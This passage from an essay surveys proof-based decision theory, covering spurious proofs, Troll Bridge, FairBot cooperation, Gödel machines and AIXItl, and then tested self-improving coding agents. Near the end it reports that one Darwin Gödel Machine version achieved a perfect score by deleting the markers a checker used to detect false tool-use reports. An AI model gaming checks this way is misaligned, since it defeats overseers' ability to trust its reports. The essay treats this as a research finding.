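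Eisenstat locates the error in step 2, which infers from the action that the search succeeded. The search causes the action, so this step reasons backwards from effect to cause. The inference is logically valid, but it isn't how we normally work out the consequences of an action.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to fix the idea by adding "PA is consistent" to the premises and scoring each payoff by how short its proof is compared with the proof of its negation. In the example above, a payoff of 10 now follows almost immediately, while proving a payoff of 0 requires Gödel's theorem. An update to the post reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too.

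Another proposal borrows a trick from the logician J. Barkley Rosser and needs no oracle. For each action, the agent searches proofs in order of length. If it first finds a proof that the action yields some payoff, it records that payoff and goes on to the next action. If it first finds a proof that it does not take the action, it takes the action immediately. Suppose the shortest proof of a payoff for some action has length n. Then, if PA is consistent, no proof of length n or less can show that the agent avoids the action, because finding it would make the agent take the action. The agent therefore never derives a false payoff by first proving that it won't take the action.

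This is the chicken rule applied during the search, as its inventor acknowledged after Nesov pointed it out. It requires every action to have a provable payoff. It also does not rule out some other kind of short proof of a spurious payoff, which the agent would find before the genuine proof.

Making the agent less certain of its situation doesn't remove the problem either. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can still make the same mistake when reasoning about that case. Random exploration, in which the agent occasionally tries an action regardless of its proofs, is a more serious remedy, but it turns the agent into one that learns from experience.

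### The troll under the bridge

Eisenstat's counterexample is better known as a story, which Abram Demski tells in *Troll Bridge*. An agent can cross a river by wading, which is worth 0, or by using a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason, such as unsound logic. In the formal version, crossing the bridge is worth 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it is not.

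Suppose the agent tries the payoffs 10, 0 and −10 in that order. For each payoff it looks first for a proof that crossing leads to it, then for a proof that staying off the bridge does, and it acts on the first proof it finds. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, U = −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves C, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent stops at the payoff of 0 at the latest, because staying off the bridge provably pays 0. So it can only have crossed because it found a proof that crossing leads to 10 or to 0.
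3. Either proof conflicts with C, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
4. From this, PA proves that crossing leads to 10, since a false premise implies anything. That is the first thing the agent looks for, so PA also proves that the agent crosses.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. So U = −10.
6. This shows that if PA proves C, then C is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

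The agent concludes that the bridge would blow up and does not cross. But PA is consistent, and a program that simply crossed would get 10.

Demski objects to the agent's reason for refusing to cross, not to the refusal itself. The bridge's safety depends on the consistency of PA, which the agent can't prove, so an agent that acts only on proofs has no grounds for crossing. But Demski thinks it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, and it is certain of disaster. It also reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

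A commenter thought the reasoning was perfectly sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent reasoner can prove its own consistency, so the bridge blows up, and it is better not to cross.

Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that putting the queen in danger would force checkmate in four moves. But the player thinks that only bad players put their queens in danger, and that a bad player would bungle the next four moves, so the sacrifice would fail. Rejecting the move for that reason is a mistake, because the only evidence that the player would bungle the follow-up is the move itself. The commenter replied that someone whose skill varies from day to day might sensibly take a foolish-looking move as a sign that their next moves will be bad too. Demski accepted this, but still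 objected to calling a move foolish only because foolish moves would follow, and expecting those only because the first move was foolish.

Demski nearly conceded the point for the proof-based version. Supporters of proof-based agents had argued to him that an agent may properly treat PA's consistency as depending on its action here, and he regards this as the crux. Another commenter suggested a compromise in which an onlooker who sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is broken and expect an explosion, while the agent, which is still deciding, should consider only what its crossing would cause. This matches Eisenstat's diagnosis and seems right, though nobody in the exchange had a formal rule for separating the two kinds of inference.

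The case for calling it a mistake is much stronger when the agent can weigh risks. Demski gives a version in which the agent assigns probability zero to anything that PA refutes. Under the chicken rule, the agent crosses if its probability of crossing is zero. Otherwise it takes the option with the higher expected utility, and stays off the bridge in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

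Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10. The agent is then certain of −10 if it crosses and of 0 if it doesn't, so it could cross only because of that clause, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The proof would again make its own conclusion true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent would refuse to cross even if an explosion meant losing only a millionth of a unit of utility and a safe crossing meant gaining 10. An agent that is nearly sure its logic is sound should cross in that case, but the calculation doesn't take its confidence into account.

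One commenter expected an agent that was unsure about logic to estimate good odds and cross. Demski replied that such an agent still has to believe any proof it finds, so it might cross safely many times, then find the proof against crossing and never cross again. Another objection was that the result depends on details of the agent's code, such as how it breaks ties. Demski answered that the troll can be adjusted to match, and that good sense shouldn't depend on such details anyway.

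All these versions of Troll Bridge involve some form of the chicken rule, which also protects agents from the 5-and-10 problem. Demski does not recommend dropping the rule, because ordinary spurious proofs are much more common than trolls. The 5-and-10 problem can arise in an ordinary world if the agent searches for proofs in an unlucky order, while Troll Bridge requires a troll that examines why the agent crossed. Keeping the rule and losing to the troll therefore seems the less harmful failure until someone has a better account of what would happen if an agent took an action it will not take.

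## What proof-based agents achieve against predictors and other agents

Each failure in the last section needed its own derivation, but provability logic turns most such derivations into routine calculation. Its formulas are built from letters that stand for sentences, the words "and", "or", "not" and "if", and the box, with no numbers or programs. According to *A primer on provability logic*, it proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the letters with sentences of arithmetic. Unlike with PA, a computer can always decide whether a formula has a proof in this logic, though long formulas may take too much time in practice.

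Provability logic also handles self-reference. If a sentence p is defined by p ↔ φ(p), and p appears in φ(p) only inside boxes, then exactly one sentence fits the definition, up to provable equivalence in PA, and a program can compute it. The solution is "true" for Henkin's sentence, p ↔ □p, and "PA is consistent" for Gödel's sentence, p ↔ ¬□p.

We can determine whether such a sentence is true by evaluating it at a series of levels. At level 0, every boxed statement counts as true. At each later level, □P counts as true only if P was true at all earlier levels. For Gödel's sentence, □p is true at level 0, so p is false there. Because p is false at level 0, □p is false at every later level, so p is true at those levels. The values always settle, and the settled value is the real one. Level 0 represents PA being inconsistent and proving everything. PA is consistent but cannot prove this, so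 level 0 limits what it can prove. Logicians call the structures behind this method Kripke frames, and *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) applies them to programs that read each other.

Soares and Fallenstein's agent is easy to restate in this logic. It searches through pairs of an outcome o and an action a, from the best outcome to the worst, and takes the action in the first pair for which □(A = a → U = o) is true. If it finds no proof, it takes the first action on its list. The world is another formula, which gives the outcome U in terms of the action A. Together, the two formulas define A in terms of itself, with A only inside boxes, so the agent's action in any such world is uniquely determined and we can calculate it.

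### Problems where only the action matters

Extensional problems, whose outcome depends only on the action taken, have a precise form in provability logic. Let P(a) be the outcome for an agent whose action is a. The problem is provably extensional if the logic proves

$$(a \leftrightarrow b) \rightarrow (P(a) \leftrightarrow P(b))$$

A problem always meets this condition if it never mentions the agent's action inside a provability operator, as in Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs the agent's program. The condition generally fails if the predictor fills the big box only when PA proves that the agent will take one box, because two agents may both take one box even though PA can prove this of only one of them.

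For every provably extensional problem, there is some true axiom that lets the agent get the best possible outcome when we add it to PA. To prove this optimality theorem, take the problem's true payoff table as the axiom:

1. Suppose the agent takes the best action. By extensionality, it gets the same outcome as a program that always takes that action, and the table lists that outcome. So the enlarged theory proves that the best action leads to the best outcome.
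2. The agent might find some other proof earlier in its search and act on it. Since the enlarged theory is sound, the agent would then get the outcome that proof promised. Its search goes from best to worst, so that outcome would be at least as good.

This looks close to cheating, because a designer who could write down the payoff table would hardly need the agent. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives a stronger form, which Paul Christiano suggested. If the agent's theory can prove which action a given rival decision procedure in this logic takes and what outcome it gets, the agent does at least as well as that rival.

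Benja Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then noticed that a strong enough statement of consistency can serve as the axiom, with no mention of payoffs. The first statement is "PA is consistent", the second is that PA remains consistent with the first added, and so on. For any problem written in provability logic, adding some statement in this sequence lets the agent prove everything it needs to know.

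Suppose action 1 pays 20 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always pays 10. Using PA alone, the agent takes action 2, as it did when the other payoff depended on the consistency of set theory. If we add "PA is consistent" as an axiom, the agent immediately proves that action 1 pays 20 and takes it.

### Why no fixed agent does best everywhere

LessWrong contributor drnickbone found a way to build an extensional problem that defeats any chosen agent. The problem computes what that agent would do in that same problem, then gives 5 to any agent that takes the same action and 10 to any agent that takes a different one. The chosen agent necessarily gets 5. If there are two actions, a program that always takes the other one gets 10.

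Such "evil" problems are extensional, because every agent that takes the same action gets the same payoff. The chosen agent's action is a fixed part of the problem, like a number in a payoff table.

The optimality theorem lets us choose the axiom after seeing the problem, whereas an evil problem is constructed after the agent and all its axioms are fixed. Suppose the agent using PA takes action 1 and gets 5. A second agent with a strong enough consistency axiom can prove that the first agent takes action 1, so it takes action 2 and gets 10. But the second agent and every stronger agent after it have evil problems of their own.

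One reader did not think this was a serious defect, because the rival wins by knowing the answer to a calculation slightly too hard for the chosen agent. The agent could do equally well if it were told what the rival would do. This argument seems right for evil problems, which nobody would meet by accident. It is less reassuring about predictors, which can defeat these agents without targeting any particular one.

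One predictor pays a prize if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and another pays a prize if PA proves that it takes action 2. For each predictor, a program that always takes the required action wins, but no agent that acts only on what PA can prove wins both prizes. If PA is inconsistent, it proves every statement, so such an agent does the same thing in both problems. PA can therefore prove that if the agent acts differently in the two problems, PA is consistent. To win both prizes, the agent would need PA to prove that it acts differently, and PA would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible if PA is consistent.

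### When the agent can work out the prediction

A version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor" gives the agent more computing power than the predictor. The agent can work out what the predictor has put in the big box, and then takes both boxes because doing so yields 1,000 dollars more whatever the big box contains. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, but it can predict this choice by general reasoning, so it leaves the big box empty. A less capable agent that took only the big box would get 1,000,000 dollars.

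*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* works out two formal cases. In each, one side searches all proofs in PA. The other searches only proofs up to some large length N, but it uses standard set theory, which can prove that PA is sound.

| Agent's search | Predictor's search | What the agent does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set theory, proofs up to length N | PA, proofs of any length | Takes one box | 1,000,000 |
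| PA, proofs of any length | Set theory, proofs up to length N | Takes both boxes | 1,000 |

In the first case, the agent's theory proves that the predictor will be right. Whatever PA proves about the agent is true. Because the agent's search is limited, PA can follow every step of it and prove what the agent does. The agent therefore has a short proof that taking one box leads to 1,000,000. It cannot prove that anything pays more, so it takes one box.

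In the second case, only the predictor's search is limited, so PA can prove its outcome. PA then proves that taking both boxes pays 1,001,000 if the big box is full and 1,000 if it is empty. The agent takes both boxes either way. Set theory has a short proof of all this, so the predictor foresees the agent's choice and leaves the big box empty.

A commenter on the post points out that the agent's theory in the second case does not prove that the predictor's theory is consistent, so one could argue that taking both boxes is right. The commenter worries that PA proves that taking one box would pay nothing and does not prove that it would pay 1,000,000. In the first case the agent did well because it could trust the predictor's theory and could not search far enough to determine what was in the box first.

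Slepnev's number game, which *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* discusses, has the same structure. A human and an agent each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each is paid their own number. Otherwise both get nothing. If the agent can simulate the human and always makes the best reply, the human can safely write 9, because the agent will foresee this and write 1.

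### Programs that cooperate by proof

In a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code, each program is both an agent and a predictor. The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, which cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit it, but two copies stop cooperating if a variable is renamed in one of them. A program that simulated its opponent instead of comparing code would run forever against a copy of itself.

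Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot:

```
FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C":  return C
    else:                           return D
```

FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. If PA is sound, FairBot therefore never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable.

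Two FairBots seem able either to cooperate or to defect, since both results fit their code. Slepnev proved that they cooperate. Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B that the second cooperates with the first. PA proves each of these lines:

1. □B → A and □A → B, from the code of the two programs.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), from line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both contains a proof of each.
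4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

Whether two copies of a program cooperate or defect depends on which action requires a proof. Two copies of a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects will defect against each other, even though the program sounds more generous than FairBot. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with C and D exchanged.

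FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. With the earlier payoffs, FairBot gets 2 from this when it could get 3 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this weakness. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA+1 is PA with "PA is consistent" as an extra axiom.

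The second check distinguishes FairBot from CooperateBot, but it needs a stronger system than PA. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because its search for a proof fails. If PA were inconsistent, the search would succeed, so PA cannot prove that the search fails without proving its own consistency. The check therefore uses PA+1, which can prove that the search fails. Going through the levels gives the results below, with the first program's action listed first.

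| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 onwards (the real result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot and DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot and CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C |
| PrudentBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot and PrudentBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot with PA for both checks, against itself | C, C | D, D | D, D |

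If PrudentBot asked only how its opponent treats it, it could not cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that any program of this logical type that asks only about its own match, and provably cooperates with FairBot, also cooperates with CooperateBot. Once PA proves that FairBot cooperates with such a program, the program cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

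Defecting against a program that always cooperates may seem unfair, but Barasz and colleagues defend it with the example of a person with a cold who must decide whether to go out. The virus could in theory mutate and put its host in hospital, and it "cooperates" by not doing so, yet nobody thinks the host owes it a chance to infect friends in return. The example supports defecting against things that cannot predict us, though a person who always cooperates is in a different moral position from a virus.

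PrudentBot is not the best program against every opponent. If two programs of this type ever behave differently, some third program cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot. There are also FairBots that use ever stronger consistency assumptions, and any program of this type that defects against DefectBot cooperates with at most finitely many of them.

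In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, and the usual solution is for each player to toss a coin. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma* shows that this game has no equilibrium when the players submit programs of this type, even if they pick their programs at random. This is because nearly all the probability in any random choice falls on some finite set of programs, and a stronger program can predict every program in that set. In games with several cooperative outcomes, FairBot's rule doesn't specify which one to pick, so its designers would still face the selection problem that renegotiating programs only partly solve.

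### Cooperation with limited proofs

FairBot needs a halting oracle because its proof search has no limit. A bounded version considers only proofs of at most k characters. Two copies of this version seem bound to defect against each other. Each needs a proof within the limit that the other will find a proof within the limit, and each proof would seemingly have to contain the next.

Critch (2016) proved that they cooperate once k is large enough. Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters". Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that depends on k. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem applies if the theory proves, for all large enough k,

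$$\Box_{f(k)}\, p(k) \rightarrow p(k)$$

The theory then proves p(k) for all large enough k, provided f(k) grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k. For the two FairBots, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate, and f(k) is roughly k.

The logarithm comes from the number of digits in k. The argument for cooperation has the same number of steps whatever k is, and grows only because some of its lines mention k. Suppose the proof takes 10,000 characters for each digit of k. If k is 10,000, the proof needs 50,000 characters and exceeds the limit. If k is 1,000,000, it needs 70,000 characters and fits. The theory must also allow a proof that some text is a valid proof to be not much longer than the text itself.

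The two programs don't have to be copies. Critch calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever there is a proof that its opponent cooperates and the proof is no longer than k plus an allowance G, which depends on the length of the opponent's code. Any two such programs cooperate if their values of k are large enough and the allowance grows fast enough with code length. This result guarantees that a proof exists within the limit, but a search may not be able to find it in practice.

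Limits on proof length also create a difficulty that Löb's theorem does not resolve. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove that a search for a proof of at most k characters can fail even though no proof of at most k characters shows that it failed. In one of their examples, a program defects only if it can prove that its opponent is one particular program. Its search fails against a limited FairBot, so it cooperates. FairBot will cooperate back only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that this search, which has the same limit, fails.

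Nobody knows whether such a proof exists. The answer depends on how many characters a theory needs to prove that it has no proof of a contradiction up to n characters long, which is an open problem. PrudentBot deals with its version of this difficulty by using PA+1, but a program that can only search proofs up to a fixed length can only raise that length.

Duclaux and colleagues settled another match with a symmetry argument. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, had left open what happens when a limited FairBot meets the program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Exchanging C and D turns each program into the other. In the theory that Duclaux and colleagues use, the same exchange turns every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never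 cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and the other program cooperates.

### Avoiding Löb's theorem

James Payor found a way to prove cooperation that does not use Löb's theorem. His lemma is that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. The proof takes six lines:

1. x → (□x → x), which holds for any x.
2. □x → □(□x → x), by adequacy and formal modus ponens from line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, which is the supposition.
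4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), by adequacy from line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) takes x to be "everyone in the group cooperates". He reads □x → x as a form of trustworthiness, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The lemma's assumption is then that the group will cooperate if it verifies its own trustworthiness.

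In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, three agents with three different proof systems each make this check before cooperating, and it follows that all three cooperate. The proof takes about six lines, compared with about 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem. It does not need the extra self-referential sentence L, because the agents' code is already self-referential. But the agents must follow a different rule from FairBot's, so the lemma does not shorten the proof that two ordinary FairBots cooperate. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) notes that both results also hold in reverse, so if PA proves x, it also proves the supposition that each result requires.

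### Does cooperation survive outside the logic?

FairBots can cooperate even if they use different programming languages or different formal theories. Their theories only need to share a core strong enough for the argument above. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot using PA+1 will cooperate with one that uses PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", although the two theories contradict each other.

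The second of those FairBots can be exploited, however. Suppose its opponent cooperates only if PA proves that 0 = 1. The opponent defects, but FairBot's unsound theory proves that it cooperates, so FairBot cooperates and gets the worst payoff. Two FairBots will cooperate if their theories share a common core, but each is protected from exploitation only if its own theory is right about its opponent.

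Barasz and colleagues also warn that their setting is artificial, because each program receives its opponent's true source code. Real code is often hard to analyse even when it is available. In a 2013 LessWrong tournament, programs received each other's source code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), program analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A later tournament let programs simulate each other safely instead.

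Language models can now do some of this reading. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time on the original code. It scored 88.0% when the researchers removed the comments and class names, and 84.2% when they also replaced all the other names with meaningless strings. Every model they tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning did better with it. Mistral Small rose from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code.

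Newer models would presumably score higher, but this is an easier task than FairBot's. The strategies faced a fixed opponent, so the model never had to predict a program whose behaviour depended on the model's own choice. Predicting correctly 88% of the time also gives no guarantee against an opponent designed to mislead.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match lasted ten rounds of writing, and each pairing had ten separate runs. Before each new round, each copy could see its opponent's previous program and the results so far. Some copies were told only to maximise their payoff, others were also told to avoid deception, and others were allowed to deceive where it helped.

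The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, and none used formal verification. The models kept adapting, but mostly by rewriting their programs between rounds. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple rules that reciprocate cooperation. Such rules work without proofs when the game is repeated, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether models could cooperate in a single round, as FairBots do.

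Duclaux and colleagues studied proof-based programs using results proved in Lean. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, and Lean checked every theorem. The researchers took eight programs, including a limited FairBot, and simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. When every program could read its opponent's code, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. Two matches depended on the open problem about proof length. When the researchers assumed the opposite answer for those matches, 95.9% of populations still reached full cooperation.

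In another setting, each program sees only a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. One version of FairBot cooperates if the candidates that provably cooperate with it have a high enough total probability. It can be exploited, because its actual opponent may be one of the other candidates. In the experiments, programs generally cooperated more when they could learn more about each other.

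The advantage disappears if the programs can learn too little about each other. Suppose each player can always switch to a program that takes any action the player likes and looks the same to the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are then the same as in the ordinary game, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Testing a program without seeing its code does not rule out such a switch, because the program can behave well on the test inputs and differently on all the others.

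## Machines that change their program only when a proof shows a gain

A proof-based agent can treat a change to its own program as another possible action, and make the change only if it can prove that the change helps. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that follows this rule and can rewrite any of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

### How the Gödel machine works

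The machine's first program has two parts. One deals with the outside world by any method the designer likes, even a poor one, and the other searches for proofs. The usual goal is to maximise the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life.

The designer supplies the axioms. They describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what the first program is, how the environment might respond, what each computation costs and how to calculate utility. The machine then works as follows:

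1. While one part of the program acts in the world, the other tries out short programs that write proofs. These can add axioms, apply rules of inference and record what is in the machine's memory, but they cannot add an invalid step.
2. Along with a proof, they write a candidate program to replace the current software.
3. The searcher checks whether the proof ends in a target theorem, which states that switching to the candidate at a certain time *t* has higher expected utility than not switching.
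4. If it does, and *t* has not yet passed, the machine sets a one-bit switch to 1 and hands control to the candidate at time *t*. The candidate may then overwrite everything, including the searcher.

If s is the state of the machine's memory at time *t* and Env is the state of the environment, the target theorem has the form

$$u(s \text{ with switch} = 1,\ Env) \;>\; u(s \text{ with switch} = 0,\ Env)$$

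The right-hand side is the value of continuing as before, including the search. Suppose the machine has 100 days left and earns 1 a day. It finds a candidate program that would earn 2 a day but has no proof searcher. It can also prove that ten more days of searching would produce a program that earns 3 a day. Switching now is worth 200, while waiting is worth 10 · 1 + 90 · 3 = 280, so the machine has no proof that switching is better. If the candidate kept the searcher running at the same speed, switching would be worth 10 · 2 + 90 · 3 = 290, and the machine could accept it.

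Schmidhuber calls such a switch globally optimal because it is better than waiting for any alternative the searcher might produce later. There may still be a better program that the searcher would never find. His theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but a gain is guaranteed only if they are also sound.

The proof doesn't have to include a value for either option. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes negligible time to make. It may be easy to prove that this change is worthwhile without knowing how much reward the machine will collect over its life. The rest of the machine's life is like the shared component X in the choice between X + 3 and X + 1.

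The form of the theorem also guards against the kind of spurious proof that arises in the 5-and-10 problem. The theorem is about the utility that results from a memory state in which someone has replaced the switch bit, not about what follows from the premise "the switch is 1", which may be false. But the environment is the same on both sides of the inequality. If a predictor has already read the machine's code and filled a box accordingly, the comparison treats the box's contents as fixed, as the two-boxer does in Newcomb's problem.

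### Following the highest guaranteed value

Hutter also designed AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on time and program length. The idea goes back to his 2000 report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and his *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the full construction. AIXItl chooses among programs that each produce an action and a claim, Hutter's term for a numerical estimate of the agent's future reward if it follows that program from now on.

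AIXItl considers only programs that provably never overrate themselves. If w is a program's claim in some cycle and V is the expected reward from following it, by AIXI's own probabilities, there must be a proof that

$$w \le V \quad \text{in every cycle and after every possible history}$$

The agent has three limits: l_P on the length of a proof, l on the length of a program, and t on a program's running time in each cycle. It works as follows:

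1. Before acting at all, go through every text of l_P bits and keep the programs for which one of these texts proves the condition. Discard any program longer than l.
2. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs for up to t steps. If a program doesn't finish in time, set its claim to 0.
3. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, observe the result and start the next cycle.

The running times are

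$$\text{set-up: } O(l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}) \qquad\qquad \text{each cycle: } O(2^{l} \cdot t)$$

There are 2^(l_P) texts to check, and checking each one takes up to about l_P² steps. After that, the agent may have to run as many as 2^l programs in every cycle. A limit of 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, allows around 10³⁰ programs.

Each program's claimed value is a guaranteed lower bound on its true value, and AIXItl compares only these bounds. Suppose program A has a true value of 90 and a claimed value of 60, while program B has a true value of 70 and a claimed value of 65. AIXItl follows B. This cautious choice resembles Γ-maximin. It doesn't prove that B is better than A, which would require an upper bound on A's value that AIXItl doesn't have.

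Hutter's optimality theorem is about claims as well. In every situation, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. A program that acts brilliantly but can't justify a high claim is ranked no higher for it, as Hutter acknowledges. Another weakness is that the agent may change programs in every cycle. B's claim of 65 is based on the agent continuing to follow B, but B may claim less in the next cycle, and the agent may then switch to a program that can't continue B's strategy. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through.

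AIXItl cannot improve its own proof search, even if that search is wasteful. Schmidhuber suggests using AIXItl as the Gödel machine's first method for acting. If pressing a lever always earns a reward, and the axioms make this easy to prove, the machine can quickly prove that it should abandon AIXItl's enormous set-up phase and start pressing the lever.

### What the guarantees depend on

A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove useful, and one can construct environments in which it never proves any useful. Schmidhuber replies that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". His reply is hard to accept, because engineers regularly adopt improvements after testing them, without proving that they will help. The machine could in principle prove that running a test is worthwhile, but the proof would need axioms about what test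 results show.

Schmidhuber expects small rewrites to be easier to justify than complete ones. He imagines an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m., when the shop closes at 8:30. The agent has no time to plan the best route, but it should be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying at home, though even this proof needs axioms about shops, roads and hunger.

If those axioms are wrong, a valid proof can lead a machine to make a harmful change. Suppose a delivery robot's axioms put the chance of ice on a mountain road at 1 percent when it is really 30 percent. The robot may correctly prove from them that rewriting its program to favour that road raises its expected utility, and then repeatedly slide off the road in winter. Checking the proof again would not reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in the axioms.

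Probabilities don't remove this dependence. Schmidhuber points out that the axioms can describe an uncertain world and even unreliable hardware, in which case the machine proves statements about expected values. But Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the machine must still assume some prior probabilities for different environments, and must assume that its memory is reliable. He concludes that proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. That seems right about what a proof concludes, though a proof does rule out mistakes in the reasoning from the assumptions to the conclusion.

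### What no automatic gate can decide

A looser system could replace the proof search with any automatic gate, a program that always either accepts or rejects a proposed update. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else.

Suppose a program scores 1 if it prints 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise, including when it runs forever. The current program p scores 0. A proposed replacement, q, contains its own text and runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q. Then q prints 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects.

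| The gate's decision | What q prints | q's score | The gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | It accepted an update that brings no gain |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | It rejected a real improvement |

Moser and colleagues show that several ways around this also fail. Letting the gate flip coins and err up to a third of the time doesn't help, because an ordinary program could simulate every sequence of flips and so turn it into a gate that doesn't use chance. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists. No searcher can find an improvement in every list of proposals that contains one, because the list can include a program that depends on the searcher's answer.

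A gate that requires proofs from a sound theory never accepts a bad update, so it must reject some good ones, in fact infinitely many. Confirming an improvement over a program p requires a proof that p scores 0. Some programs score 0 only because they run forever, and no fixed theory can prove this for all of them.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that these are worst-case results built from classical tools. The result about gates is close to Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide any question about what other programs compute, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Gates can still be useful, because most updates don't run the gate on themselves. The result about gates matters most in practice when whatever writes the updates has learned to predict what the gate will accept.

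A gate can avoid the problem by giving each program a fixed number of steps and considering a fixed number of proposals. It can then run them all and find any that does better within those limits. The program q can no longer make the gate fail, because q would have to run the whole gate inside itself and would run out of steps.

### Tests in place of proofs

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that rewrites its own code and tests each change instead of requiring a proof that the change is a gain. A language model proposes a change to a coding agent's own code, and the system runs the changed agent on a benchmark of programming tasks. The system archives every version that can still edit code and chooses among them for further modification, favouring those with high scores.

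On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from GitHub, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same, so the gains came from changes to the code around it. Newer models score far higher on such tasks, so the size of the improvement is more informative than the final scores.

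The archive keeps some versions that score worse than the ones they came from, because a later change may build on them. The Gödel machine's target theorem also accounts for later rewrites, but it requires a proof, whereas the archive only keeps versions available for further changes. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues this line of work with what its subtitle calls "comparative evolution" of coding agents.

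Test results can mislead even when nobody is trying to cheat. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates to a program that faces a set of tasks under a time limit. Each update makes the program fast at one more task and makes it fail another that it used to solve slowly. With ten tasks, the series goes like this:

| Update | Solved in time | Solved too slowly to count | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
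|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every update raises the measured score and lowers the true one. Testing occasionally with a much longer time limit would expose the loss.

A rewrite can also exploit the test. In one experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine had to stop an agent from falsely reporting that it had used its tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checker used to detect false reports.

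### How small errors can grow

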